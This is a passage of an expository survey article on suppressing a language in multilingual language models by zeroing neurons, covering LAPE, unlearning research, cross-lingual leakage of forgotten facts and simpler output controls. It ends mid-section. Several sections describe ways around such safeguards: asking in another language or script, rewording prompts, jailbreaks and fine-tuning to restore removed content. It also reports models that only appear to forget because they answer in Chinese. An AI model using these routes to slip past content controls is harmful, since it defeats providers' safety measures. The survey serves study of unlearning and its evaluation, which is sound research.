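# Suppressing a language in an AI model by deactivating neurons: uses for content control and how easily it is reversed

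## What it means to switch off a language in a model

A multilingual language model is a single neural network that reads and writes many languages. It has no separate part for Korean or Spanish, but some of its neurons are active mainly when the text is in one language. Several research groups have found that setting those neurons to zero damages that language far more than the others. Suppressing a language by deactivating neurons means finding the neurons associated with it and switching them off while the rest of the model keeps running. Whether this method could control a model's output depends on which abilities the model loses and how much work it takes to restore them.

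### Tokens, layers and neurons

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Inside the model each token is a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Llama 2 7B, a model with seven billion parameters that Meta released for download in 2023, has 32 of them. (Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts.)

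In each layer, an attention block mixes information from earlier tokens into the vector, and a feed-forward block then processes each token separately. Each block adds its result to the vector, and the sum passes to the next layer. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into next-token probabilities.

The neurons sit in the feed-forward block. In its simplest form the block multiplies the incoming vector x by a matrix W₁, applies a fixed non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix W₂:

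FFN(x) = act(xW₁)W₂ = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Each aᵢ is the activation of one neuron, a number that the model computes anew for every token. Each vᵢ is a row of W₂, a fixed direction that the neuron acquired in training. The neuron's only contribution is to add vᵢ, scaled by aᵢ, to the running sum. Deactivating a neuron, also called ablating it, means setting aᵢ to zero, which removes vᵢ from the sum. Llama models multiply two numbers to get each aᵢ, but the sum has the same form.

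Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, count about 352,000 neurons in Llama 2 7B and 2.29 million in the 70-billion-parameter version. They identify the language-specific ones with a score, LAPE, that is low when a neuron's activity is concentrated on few languages. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, call any single row or column of a weight matrix a neuron, including those in the attention blocks, so percentages of neurons in the two papers are not directly comparable.

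### How a model gets from one language to another

Language models are usually described as processing multilingual text in three stages. Early layers turn the input into internal representations that are largely shared across languages, middle layers process those representations, and late layers turn the result into words of one language. Zhao and colleagues arrived at this description by converting the vectors at each layer into vocabulary tokens while a model processed non-English questions. The early layers yielded mostly non-English tokens, the middle layers mostly English, and the last layers non-English again.

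Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, saw a similar movement in Llama 3 8B. They gave the model sentences with the same meaning in five languages and plotted the resulting vectors. The vectors for different languages started apart, drew together in the middle layers and separated again at the end, although Japanese and Korean never fully merged with the others. Two sets of neurons caused much of this movement. One set, in the early and middle layers, moves input towards the shared region. The other, mostly in the last layer, moves the result towards a particular language, and these late neurons are more likely to be language-specific.

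The shared middle layers do not depend on English either. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports the same rise and fall in a GPT-2 model trained on equal parts French, German, Arabic and Chinese.

Plots of this kind show where information is, but not whether the model uses it. Activation patching tests this by copying an internal vector from one run of the model into another and measuring how the output changes. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) took translations that a model did badly, such as Kashmiri to Chinese, and patched in a vector from a run where it had translated the same content well, such as Hindi to English, one layer at a time. In Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 34 layers, patches before layer 15 did almost nothing. At layers 15 and 16 the output switched to English, whether the copied vector came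 from the same sentence or a random one. Content began to carry over at layer 17, and the choice of a particular non-English language mostly took effect at layers 22 to 24. Qwen 3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same order at different depths.

Qian and Scherrer also produced the English flip without copying any single run. They subtracted the average vector of the failing runs from that of the successful runs and added the difference. A fixed direction like this is called a steering vector, and adding or subtracting one while the model runs is called steering. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, but it requires access to the model's internals.

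The three-stage picture needs correcting because the middle layers also carry information about which language a sentence is in. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, trained a simple classifier to name the language of a sentence from the vectors of Llama 3.2 1B, for about 200 languages. It scored between 0.88 and 0.91 out of 1 at each of the 16 layers. The middle layers can still handle content shared across languages, since a vector can carry both that content and a language label, and a classifier can read the label whether or not the model's next step depends on it. But because the language can be identified at every layer, zeroing neurons near the output may leave plenty of information about it in earlier layers.

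### Four things that "suppressing a language" can mean

Switching off Korean in a model could have several effects. The model might stop writing Korean and reply in another language, called its fallback language. It might stop understanding Korean, or lose facts it could previously give when asked in Korean. It might also continue to write Korean, but less well.

These outcomes suit different purposes. A company that only wants to avoid publishing Korean text needs the model to stop writing Korean, but would probably want it to keep understanding Korean so that it can tell a Korean speaker in English that the service is unavailable. An operator worried about harmful requests in a language that its safety filters handle poorly needs the model to stop understanding that language, and may not care whether the model can still write it.

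A model's abilities to understand a language, answer knowledge questions in it and write in it can be switched off separately to some degree. Zhao and colleagues deactivated language-specific neurons in selected parts of Vicuna 7B, a chat model built on Llama. Deactivating those in the early layers lowered reading comprehension scores by 7.9 points in non-English languages and by half a point in English. Deactivating those in the middle feed-forward blocks lowered non-English general-knowledge scores by 2 points, and deactivating those in the late layers lowered non-English summary scores by 1.1 points, with English nearly unchanged in both cases. The last two effects are small, so the evidence for a clean separation comes mostly from the reading comprehension result. When they deactivated all the language-specific neurons together, the average summary score in four languages fell from 26.6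 to 0.37.

Teaching a model a new language gives better evidence for the split between reading and writing. In *Positional Cognitive Specialization*, Salim, Ku and Pao (2026) trained Llama 2 7B on Javanese and Sundanese, changing only some of its layers. Training the last ten layers was enough for good word translation into the new language, while training the first ten did nothing for it. For translation out of the new language, the early layers mattered and the late ones hardly helped.

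Lost facts are the hardest outcome to establish, because a wrong answer in one language is weak evidence that the model has lost the fact. Tezuka and Inoue zeroed 1,000 of the neurons that carry a given language towards the shared region, 0.2 per cent of the total, and repeated questions that Llama 3 8B had answered well. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for Italian answers dropped from 0.64 to 0.15, while the score for Korean answers dropped by only 0.06. The model probably still had the knowledge but could no longer reach it from a question in Italian. The same question in English might well have reached it.

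A model with a language switched off may still write in it, but badly. Tang and colleagues switched off the Simplified Chinese neurons in Llama 2 70B and asked it, in Simplified Chinese, to describe the view from the top of Everest. The reply mixed Traditional Chinese characters with English sentences and put Latin letters in the middle of the mountain's Chinese name. A Chinese reader could still follow much of it, so the result would be a failure for anyone trying to keep Chinese text from reaching readers.

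Even whether a model is writing Spanish can be unclear, because some sentences are correct in both Spanish and Portuguese. Martins and Dunn collected 70 such strings, including *Este documento será publicado esta semana*. Anyone who writes a rule against one of the two languages, or tests whether the rule worked, has to decide how to treat these strings.

### Where the switch sits and who can flip it back

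An operator can deactivate neurons through the software that runs the model, in the stored weights, or during training. People who might want to undo this have different levels of access. The host of a closed service controls everything. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run and alter it at will. An ordinary user can only send the model text.

The least invasive option is a software mask, in which the program that runs the model multiplies the chosen activations by zero on every token. The weights on disk do not change, which is why Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, classify interventions at this stage as external filters. The host can remove the mask by changing the settings. If other people obtain the weights, they do not get the mask with them, so the language returns when they run the model in ordinary software.

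An operator can instead zero the corresponding numbers in the weight file. The outputs are the same as with the mask, but every copy of the file now includes the deactivation. The host can undo it if it has kept a copy of the original file. Outsiders can undo it by copying the missing numbers from an unedited version, if one is public. Otherwise they have to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a comparatively small set of data. Fine-tuning cannot revive a neuron if every weight into and out of it has been zeroed, because the correction that training computes for each of those weights is also zero, but other neurons can still take over its work.

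The most elaborate option, described in *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), reserves a small share of neurons and attention heads for the unwanted language before training begins. During training, text labelled as that language updates only the reserved parts, and some of the other text is processed with those parts set to zero so that the model learns to work without them. After training, the developer permanently sets them to zero. A host who saved a copy of the model just before this last step can restore the language. Anyone who has only the final model has to retrain it on the language, which takes less work the more the language leaked into the rest of the network during the original training.

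A user who can only type prompts cannot lift a mask or restore a weight, but may be able to get around a weak suppression. Yoon and colleagues list paraphrases, mixed questions, questions in other languages and jailbreaks (prompts worded to slip past a model's restrictions) among the simple variations that often bring back supposedly forgotten content. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, found that once repeated deletions had wrecked a model's performance across the board, neither clever prompts nor five worked examples in the prompt restored it, though brief fine-tuning often did. Both results concern facts, code and similar material, so they apply to whole languages only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable, and it suggests that deeper damage may stop users who can only type prompts while barely hindering anyone who can change the weights.

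### Suppressed or removed

Xu and colleagues describe information that fine-tuning easily restores as "merely suppressed, not genuinely erased". The same distinction applies to a language. When a language is suppressed, the model no longer shows the ability to use it but still contains what underlies that ability. If the language has been removed, the ability is gone, and regaining it takes about as much effort as teaching the language to a model that never had it.

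A model that only suppresses an ability can behave the same way as one that lacks it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model until its outputs almost exactly matched those of an "oracle", a model trained without the unwanted material. When they then trained both models on that material, the fine-tuned model learned it significantly faster because its weights had kept the ability.

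The relearning test therefore compares the suspect model with one of the same design that never saw the language. Testers fine-tune both on the same text in that language and record how much text each needs to reach a chosen level of skill. The language was suppressed if the suspect model needs a small fraction of what the comparison model needs, and removed if the two need about the same amount. Results in between are common and depend on the set-up. Xu and colleagues found that training on the deleted material itself restores an ability faster than training on related or unrelated text. The size of each training step also matters, so the study with the oracle tried several sizes and counted the fastest recovery. That is the right choice if the worry is an attacker, who will also use whatever works best.

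Much of this work is called unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or abilities and keeps the rest. Researchers represent what to remove and what to keep with two sets of examples, called the forget set and the retain set. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for producing a model indistinguishable from one retrained without a precisely specified set of data, which would exclude zeroing some neurons.

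For a language, the more useful distinction is the one Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) draw between untraining and unlearning in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*. Untraining removes the influence of particular training documents. A model untrained on a thousand Korean documents will still write Korean, because it learned Korean from all the others. Unlearning Korean would mean matching a model that had never trained on any Korean, with the thousand documents serving only as examples of what to remove. The researchers concede that listing every instance of a behaviour in a training set may be impossible in practice. Stray Korean in otherwise English web pages, for example, would be easy to miss.

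The comparison model is also expensive. For a large commercial system it would require a second training run from scratch, so researchers mostly work with small models or use indirect measures. One of these measures applies activation patching between two models instead of between two runs of the same model. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, start with a model that knows certain facts, patch in vectors from a model that never learned them, and record how far the probability of the right answer falls at each layer. Then they patch in vectors from the model that has supposedly forgotten the facts. If the probability falls equally far, the facts are gone at that layer, and if it doesn't fall, they can still be read there. Averaging the results over the layers that matter gives a score from 0 (intact) to 1 (erased). In tests on a one-billion-parameter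 Llama model, this score was more reliable than 19 other measures at distinguishing models that had seen the data from models that had not. The method still needs a model that never learned the facts, which is easy to arrange for a small set of facts but much harder for a language.

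## Why a provider might close a language: forbidden content that survives in other languages

Most work on unlearning uses English text both to make a model forget something and to check that it has. If the model can still give the same content in Russian or Kannada, its provider could repeat the unlearning in more languages or stop the model from using the languages where unlearning failed. Deactivating language-specific neurons would be one way to close those languages.

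In *Cross-Lingual Unlearning of Selective Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, Choi, Min and Choo (2024) made the multilingual model BLOOM unlearn passages in English only, and its recall of the same passages in other languages hardly dropped. They thought this could be exploited by attackers, who had already got past GPT-4's safeguards by writing in languages with little training data.

### Teaching and unlearning facts across 174 languages

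Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) ran a much wider test in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*. Their benchmark covers 174 language-script pairs, 101 of them for languages with few digital resources. They fine-tuned three small models (Tiny Aya, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B) separately in each of 27 languages, on questions and answers about invented authors. Because the authors are invented, the facts could not have been in the models' earlier training data. They paired each of the 81 resulting models with a comparison model that was never trained on the facts to be unlearned.

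The researchers then measured the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, changing the language of the question and the language of the answer separately. Teaching raised that probability by an average of 0.82 when both stayed in the teaching language, 0.47 when only the question changed language, and 0.09 when the answer changed too. Despite that low average, the model had usable access to the fact in the other language in 54 per cent of cases. The researchers defined usable access as a probability of at least 0.10 and a gain of at least 0.05. The share was about 65 per cent for Tiny Aya and Qwen and 30 per cent for Llama.

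Next came unlearning, again in the teaching language alone, with three methods. GradDiff trains the model to do worse on the forget set and well on the retain set. SimNPO also makes the forgotten answers less likely, but pushes less hard as their probability falls. RMU disrupts the model's activations at one layer whenever it processes text from the forget set. Each run stopped once the model had lost 95 per cent of its access in the teaching language, so no method could look better just by training for longer. The measure of what was left is

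R = (p_unlearned − p_comparison) / (p_taught − p_comparison)

where each p is the probability of the correct answer. R is 0 if the unlearned model does no better than the comparison model and 1 if it has forgotten nothing. The table gives the share of access that disappeared, which is 1 − R, along with two measures of how unevenly it disappeared.

| | SimNPO | GradDiff | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access lost: question and answer in the teaching language | 97% | 100% | 100% |
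| Access lost: question in another language, answer in the teaching language | 91% | 96% | 91% |
| Access lost: question and answer in another language | 82% | 111% | 64% |
| Other languages that lost at least 90% | 30% | 71% | 18% |
| Access left in the worst language | 49% | 26% | 75% |

GradDiff looks best, but its figure of over 100 per cent means the model gave the right answer a lower probability than a model that had never seen it did. Some of this overshoot may be general damage to the model's other languages. RMU was almost perfect in the language used for unlearning, but it left three quarters of the access to the material intact in the worst of the other languages.

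A provider's list of languages to close would depend on the unlearning method, and it would often include some of the largest languages in the world, not just a few small, predictable ones. Skow and colleagues recorded which language kept the most access to the forbidden content in each of 70 unlearned models. Under RMU it was Russian 27 times, English 10 times and Arabic 6 times. Under SimNPO no language came up more than five times, and the most frequent were Kannada, North Levantine Arabic and Kamba, a language of Kenya. Under GradDiff, Russian, Simplified Chinese and North Levantine Arabic tied at four each, and in 12 models no other language kept any access above the comparison level.

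Forbidden content can survive even within the same language if the script changes. In one example, the researchers made a model unlearn a fact using Hindi questions in Latin letters, while keeping the answers in the usual Devanagari script. The probability of the right answer fell from 0.54 to below 0.001 for the romanised question, but only from 0.98 to 0.96 for the same question in Devanagari.

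Unlearning in every language helps. In models that had learned the facts in six languages, unlearning in English alone left the full fact in 55 per cent of written answers, while unlearning in all six cut this to 14 per cent. But the share of gibberish rose from 3 to 17 per cent, and doing this for 174 languages seems impractical.

Skow and colleagues therefore looked for a better way to choose a few languages for unlearning. Their method, COVER, measures how similarly a model represents the same sentences in different languages, then picks the set from which unlearning is most likely to spread to the rest. Compared with an average choice of three languages, it reduced how much of the content remained accessible in untreated languages by 8 to 27 per cent. On real news articles the improvement was 6 per cent at most. Models treated this way still gave the complete fact in about a quarter of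 their answers. The tests used small models that had been taught the facts only briefly, and unlearning could be harder in a large model trained on the same content in dozens of languages.

### English-only unlearning and answers in Chinese

A model can also seem to have forgotten information when it has only switched to another language. In *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) invented 40 people and wrote seven questions about each in English, German, Chinese, Russian and Korean. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Qwen2 7B until both knew the answers almost perfectly in all five languages, then applied unlearning in English only.

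Qwen2 answered nearly every question in Chinese, whatever language the question was in. The usual measures of forgetting compare the model's words with a reference answer, so they can count a correct answer in Chinese as forgotten when the reference is in German. On the forget set, Qwen2 scored 0.00 in English, German, Russian and Korean, and 0.64 in Chinese. It also scored close to zero on the people it was supposed to remember.

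When the researchers asked ChatGPT to judge the meaning of the answers instead, Qwen2 still gave the facts it was meant to forget half the time on average, and 43 per cent of the time for English questions. For the people it was meant to remember, the average was 92 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B, which they tested with a different set of languages, behaved similarly and answered English questions almost entirely in Spanish. Llama 2, a model trained mostly on English, answered in the language of the question.

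Hwang and colleagues suggest that the training penalised only English words, so a model that links languages closely could avoid the penalty by giving the same answer in Chinese or Spanish. This fits their finding that the switching almost vanished when the unlearning covered all five languages. The forget-set scores are all multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests the experiment used only 14 questions per language, so a gap of 0.07 between two languages is probably a single answer. The wholesale switch to Chinese is much too large to be noise from having so few questions.

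After a provider closes Korean, a low score for Korean answers to Korean questions could mean that the model has lost the content, or that it now gives the content in its fallback language. The provider can distinguish the two only by checking the answers whatever language they are in.

### Would closing the language help?

The argument for closing a language is that safeguards work less well in some languages than in others, and repairing them one language at a time is expensive and harms the model. By this reasoning, the provider should close the languages where its safeguards are weak, because a model that cannot use a language cannot leak anything in it.

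The evidence above supports the claims that safeguards are weak and repairs are costly, but it gives much less support to the claim that closing the language would stop forbidden content from getting through.

A model that no longer writes Russian may still understand it, so someone could ask in Russian and request the answer in English. In the 174-language tests, facts were far easier to reach by asking in a new language than by answering in one, with a gain of 0.47 compared with 0.09. Unlearning had removed most of this access, but a ban on Russian output would not affect the rest. To block it, the provider would also have to stop the model from understanding Russian or screen out Russian questions before they reach it. Deactivation has had modest success at suppressing understanding, as Zhao and colleagues' reading comprehension tests showed.

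If Russian is closed, users can also reach the content in Ukrainian or by rewording the question in English, and closing other languages does not prevent the rewording. Skow and colleagues give an example in which a model that had undergone unlearning gave the right answer a probability of 0.62 when an English question began "What is the full name" and 0.83 when it began "Tell me the full name".

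Closing a language with few users would shut out few people, but models are mostly weak in such languages and so have less to leak in them. The facts in the 174-language study spread best into languages such as Spanish, French, Portuguese, Danish and Vietnamese. There are exceptions, such as Kannada and Kamba, but closing the languages that leak most would also tend to shut out the most people.

Closing a language would deny its speakers the whole service because of a few requests, when nearly all of them would have been asking about something other than the forbidden content. A government that wanted a minority language off the network could also use the same method. Closing a language is therefore a poor substitute for better unlearning. It might be defensible as a stopgap on a hosted service, for a language in which the model still reveals much of the forbidden content, provided that the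 host also screens incoming questions.

### Keeping to supported languages

Providers have more ordinary reasons to restrict languages. A company may have tested its product in 40 languages and not want to be responsible for its quality in the others. Google has done something like this with its Gemini models. The documentation for one of its programming libraries, under *language constant*, lists a stop code for a reply "flagged for using an unsupported language".

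Posts on Google's developer forum describe the company withholding languages that Gemini could use. In *Gemini blocks specific language (which it knows, kannada)*, POORNIMA complained that replies to non-English prompts broke off after one letter, particularly with Kannada. Another forum member answered that Gemini almost certainly understood Kannada, but that Google had not listed it as supported. In *When will additional languages be available in Gemini?*, a developer with an app in five languages found that Spanish and English worked, while replies in Galician, Basque and Catalan stopped with an error. These are users' accounts, and the list of supported languages may have changed since.

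### Stopping replies in the wrong language

The most researched use is a milder one, preventing language confusion. Models sometimes reply in a language the user did not ask for, or switch to one partway through. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) points out that such a reply may be useless to the reader. The problem is infrequent in the best models. *Language Confusion Gate* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on a translation test, stray Chinese or Japanese characters appeared in 0.57 per cent of replies from GPT-5 Chat and 2.27 per cent from Alibaba's Qwen3 235B. Stray Latin letters appeared in 0.67 and 5.07 per cent, respectively.

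Deactivating neurons has had some success in reducing unwanted switches between languages. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) studied Llama 3 8B, which often answers in English when the user writes in another language. At the token just before each unwanted switch, they scored every neuron by how much it raised the probability of the intruding word. They then compared these scores with those from a version of the model given extra multilingual training, and picked the 100 neurons whose scores had dropped most. Setting these neurons to zero in the original model raised the share of lines in the right language from 36 to 78 per cent, averaged over 14 languages. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points on a multilingual reasoning test and by 0.2 points on sentiment analysis.

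The result depends heavily on how the neurons are chosen. Zeroing the 100 that most often ranked as important had no effect, leaving the figure at 36 per cent, while choosing them by total influence raised it to 67 per cent.

Nie and colleagues describe the result as on a par with multilingual training for most languages, which seems generous. The version with extra training wrote 98 per cent of its lines in the right language, while the edited model managed only 40 per cent in Korean and 50 per cent in Japanese. The method also needs the better-trained version to find the neurons, so a provider able to use the method could simply use that version instead. However, the edited model avoided some stray formatting that the extra training had introduced. In a talk on the work, *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-centric LLMs*, Nie (2025) called the editing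 "lightweight and reversible". That is an advantage for fixing a product but a disadvantage for keeping content away from a determined user.

### Simpler controls

A provider that wants to restrict a language has several options besides deactivation.

| Control | Cost | What it misses | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | A few words per request | Lapses, and users who argue the model out of it | The host, sometimes the user |
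| Language detector | A check on each message, and false alarms | Short, mixed or romanised text | The host |
| Blocking a script's tokens | Lost names, quotations and code | Other languages in an allowed script, transliteration | The host |
| Training | Data, computing time, some ability | Occasional lapses | Anyone who can fine-tune the model |
| Neuron deactivation | Finding the neurons, side effects | Replies in another language, broken but readable text | The host for a mask, anyone who can fine-tune for edited weights |

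An instruction such as "answer only in Japanese" takes almost no effort and is a natural first step. It is also the weakest method, since models can drift into another language even when told which one to use.

Of the controls in the table, only a detector can act directly on incoming questions without changing the model. It can block text in a permitted language or miss text in a closed one. *Unsupported language when certain names are present* describes a developer who had sorted thousands of microbes by scientific name before certain Latin names, including *Vibrio splendidus*, began to make requests fail. Short text is generally hard to classify, and Hwang and colleagues excluded one- and two-word fragments from their language measure because the detector was unreliable on them. Strings that are correct in both Spanish and Portuguese, like those Martins and Dunn collected, cannot be assigned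 to a single correct language.

Token blocking sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero just before the model picks its next token. This is simple and thorough for a language with its own script, such as Korean or Thai. It can't separate languages that share a script, and 121 of the 174 pairs in the benchmark of Skow and colleagues use Latin letters. A ban on Devanagari would remove Marathi and Nepali along with Hindi, but would let romanised Hindi through. Some tokens also hold only part of a character, so the program has to work out from the fragment which script it belongs to.

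A blanket ban also blocks text people want, such as "Python" in a Korean sentence or a Chinese phrase in a language lesson. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to predict which scripts are acceptable at each step, and blocked only the others. In a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, this cut stray Chinese and Japanese from 1.0 to 0.0 per cent of replies and stray Latin text from 4.4 to 0.4 per cent. It works so well because a suitable token is nearly always among the model's top candidates. When Qwen3 8B switched to the wrong language, a token in the right language was among the top three 99 per cent of the time. *Smoothie-Qwen* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler method that adjusts the output probabilities of selected tokens without retraining. It reduced unintended Chinese by over 95 per cent while keeping accuracy on multilingual tests.

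Both results concern a model that switches to Chinese by accident. A user who wants Chinese content can ask for it in Latin letters, and these tests give no evidence that the block would still work in that case.

Training puts the restriction into the weights, so every copy of the model has it, but the model loses some ability. Zhang and colleagues note that when DeepSeek rewarded its R1 model for reasoning in one language, performance measurably declined. According to *TLPO* (2026), training that rejects whole replies for containing a foreign word can also teach the model to avoid the valid information in them.

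For a hosted service, deactivation seems a worse choice than a detector and a token block, which are cheaper, easier to check and less likely to damage other languages. It makes more sense for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the host's detector or token block, while neurons zeroed in the file stay zeroed. Changes made by training also stay in the file, so deactivation would be worth using only if it were harder to undo than training, or more precise.

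There is no public record of a provider closing a language by deactivating neurons. The nearest case is *Qwen-Scope* (2026), in which Alibaba's Qwen Team tried to reduce unwanted switches into Chinese rather than close the language. Instead of deactivating neurons, the team trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's internal vector into a few directions from a very large set. Some of these directions were active mainly for Chinese. Subtracting one just before an unwanted switch made stray Chinese less common, while subtracting a direction for an unrelated language had almost no effect.

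Because this has to happen at every step of writing, the team then trained models with a penalty for activating the Chinese directions, but only in text that was not Chinese, so that the models would still write Chinese when asked. The share of replies with stray Chinese fell from 0.81 to 0.22 per cent in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but only from 0.96 to 0.66 per cent in one with 8 billion. Commercial providers may be doing more than they publish, and Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether any of the commercial models they tested already had a gate like theirs.

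## Llama 2: zeroing less than one per cent of neurons damages a chosen language

The idea of switching off one language by deactivating neurons comes mainly from Tang and colleagues at Renmin University of China and Microsoft Research Asia. They wanted to understand how a model trained almost entirely on English handles other languages, rather than to block any of them. They zeroed neurons to test whether they had found the ones responsible.

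Most of the tests used the base versions of Llama 2, which continue a text and have not been trained further as chat assistants. English makes up about 90 per cent of Llama 2's training text. French accounts for 0.16 per cent, Chinese and Spanish for 0.13 per cent each, and Indonesian for 0.03 per cent. The model wrote these four languages rather poorly even with all its neurons active, so the results may not apply to a modern model that writes them well.

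### How the method finds a language's neurons

In the first step of LAPE, Tang and colleagues ran Wikipedia text through the model, using 100 million tokens in each of seven languages: English, Simplified Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese. They recorded how often each neuron was active, meaning that the output of its non-linear function was above zero. (Llama models multiply this output by a second number, which the researchers did not check, to get the neuron's activation.) A neuron that is active on 54 per cent of French tokens has an activation probability of 0.54 for French.

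They then divided each of a neuron's probabilities by the sum of its probabilities over all the languages, which gives shares that add up to 1. If p′ₖ is the share for language k and there are l languages, the score is the entropy of the shares:

LAPE = −(p′₁ log p′₁ + p′₂ log p′₂ + … + p′ₗ log p′ₗ)

Entropy is low when one share is large and the others are small, and highest when all the shares are equal. The table shows the entropy of four imaginary neurons across three languages, using natural logarithms.

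| Active on French, Spanish and Japanese tokens | Shares | LAPE |
|---|---|---|
| 54%, 3%, 3% | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 1.8%, 0.1%, 0.1% | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 60%, 60%, 0% | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.69 |
| 54%, 54%, 54% | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 |

The first two neurons get the same score, although the second is almost never active and zeroing it would probably do nothing. Tang and colleagues therefore added a threshold, which they set so that only 5 per cent of all the activation probabilities in the model exceed it. In Llama 2 70B it was 0.515, so a neuron had to be active on more than half of the tokens in at least one language. Among the neurons that passed, they kept those with the lowest LAPE scores, up to 1 per cent of all the neurons in the model.

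The researchers listed each neuron under every language for which it passed the threshold, so one neuron could be on several lists. To suppress a language, they set the activations of all the neurons on its list to zero while the model ran.

The cut-off need not be 1 per cent. *Language Arithmetics* (2025), which applies LAPE to newer models, tries values from 1 to 5 per cent, and Tang and colleagues went as high as 10 per cent in a test on French. The more neurons they zeroed, the worse the model predicted French text. Its predictions in most other languages worsened much less, with Spanish the exception.

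### Where the neurons are

In the 70-billion-parameter model, the method selected about 23,000 of the 2.29 million neurons. The list for each language other than English has between 4,980 and 6,154 neurons, and the English list has 836. The seven lists have about 34,500 entries in total, so each selected neuron is on one and a half lists on average. The 1 per cent figure usually given for this work covers all seven languages. Suppressing one language other than English means zeroing between 0.2 and 0.3 per cent of the model's neurons.

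The language-specific neurons are mostly near the two ends of the model. The second of its 80 layers has about 7,000, layers 5 to 47 have about 100 each, and the last four have over 1,000 each. When the researchers gave the model the same question in different languages, its internal vectors were most alike in the layers with few language-specific neurons, which fits the idea that languages share the middle layers.

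The number of neurons in each layer also differs between languages. French and Spanish have a second concentration well before the end, with more than 170 neurons each in layer 58, where Chinese and Japanese have about 40. Chinese and Japanese have more neurons in the last two layers, with over 400 per layer for each language.

In the 7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, which was trained on a more even mix of languages, nearly all of these neurons are in the last ten of the 30 layers, rather than at both ends as in Llama 2. Each language has fewer than 20 of them in the first 20 layers. Since early layers matter more for understanding a language and late layers for writing it, deactivating these neurons would probably interfere with both abilities in Llama 2 but mostly with writing in BLOOM.

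The short list of English neurons is odd for a model trained mainly on English. Tang and colleagues suggest that a dominant language needs fewer neurons of its own. Alternatively, LAPE may miss English neurons because it selects neurons that are rarely active in other languages. If the model relies on English-like representations for every language, the neurons that matter most for English will be active whatever the language.

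LAPE also ignores negative activations. Llama's activation function lets small negative numbers through, so a neuron that LAPE counts as inactive still contributes to the layer's output. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports that disabling LAPE's English neurons in Llama 3.1 8B did not measurably damage English. A method that compares the full range of activations, including negative ones, found English neurons that did clearly damage English when disabled. This makes it more likely that English neurons exist and LAPE misses them.

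### What zeroing did to each language

The researchers first measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a given text. At each position the model gives some probability p to the token that actually comes next. Over a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A model has a perplexity of 10 if it gives every correct token a probability of one tenth. The test text was a million tokens of Wikipedia per language, all from after September 2022 so that it could not have been in the models' training data.

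When Tang and colleagues used LAPE to identify one language's neurons in Llama 2 7B and zeroed them, perplexity rose mainly for that language. Other ways of choosing what to zero worked less well. Zeroing the neurons that were active more than 95 per cent of the time in a language gave no clear pattern, and neither did zeroing the weights that changed least when the model trained on instructions in that language. A variant of LAPE that used the average size of activations instead of their frequency found language-related neurons, but zeroing the Indonesian ones also damaged Spanish. LAPE gave similar results across languages in larger versions of Llama 2 and in BLOOM, OPT, Mistral and Phi-2.

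They then tested writing by translating a set of open-ended questions, excluding mathematics and programming, into six languages and having Llama 2 70B answer them. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10. Each row of the table is a tested language, and each column shows which neurons were set to zero. Bold marks the scores for a language whose own neurons were set to zero.

| Language tested | None | Random | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
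|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.30 | 4.18 | **2.46** | 3.69 | 3.51 | 3.93 | 3.67 | 3.21 |
| French | 4.19 | 4.22 | 3.56 | **2.50** | 2.57 | 3.19 | 3.10 | 3.69 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.96 | 2.29 | **2.01** | 2.49 | 2.67 | 3.07 |
| Vietnamese | 3.70 | 3.53 | 3.64 | 3.01 | 3.14 | **2.74** | 3.21 | 3.49 |
| Indonesian | 4.16 | 4.42 | 3.56 | 3.59 | 3.34 | 3.59 | **2.84** | 3.37 |
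| Japanese | 2.86 | 2.99 | 2.31 | 2.76 | 2.56 | 2.74 | 2.80 | **1.84** |

Llama 2 scored lowest in each language when that language's own neurons were zeroed. The drop ranged from 0.96 points for Vietnamese to 1.84 for Chinese. Zeroing random neurons moved the scores by no more than 0.26 points in either direction, so the damage depends on which neurons are zeroed.

### Damage to other languages

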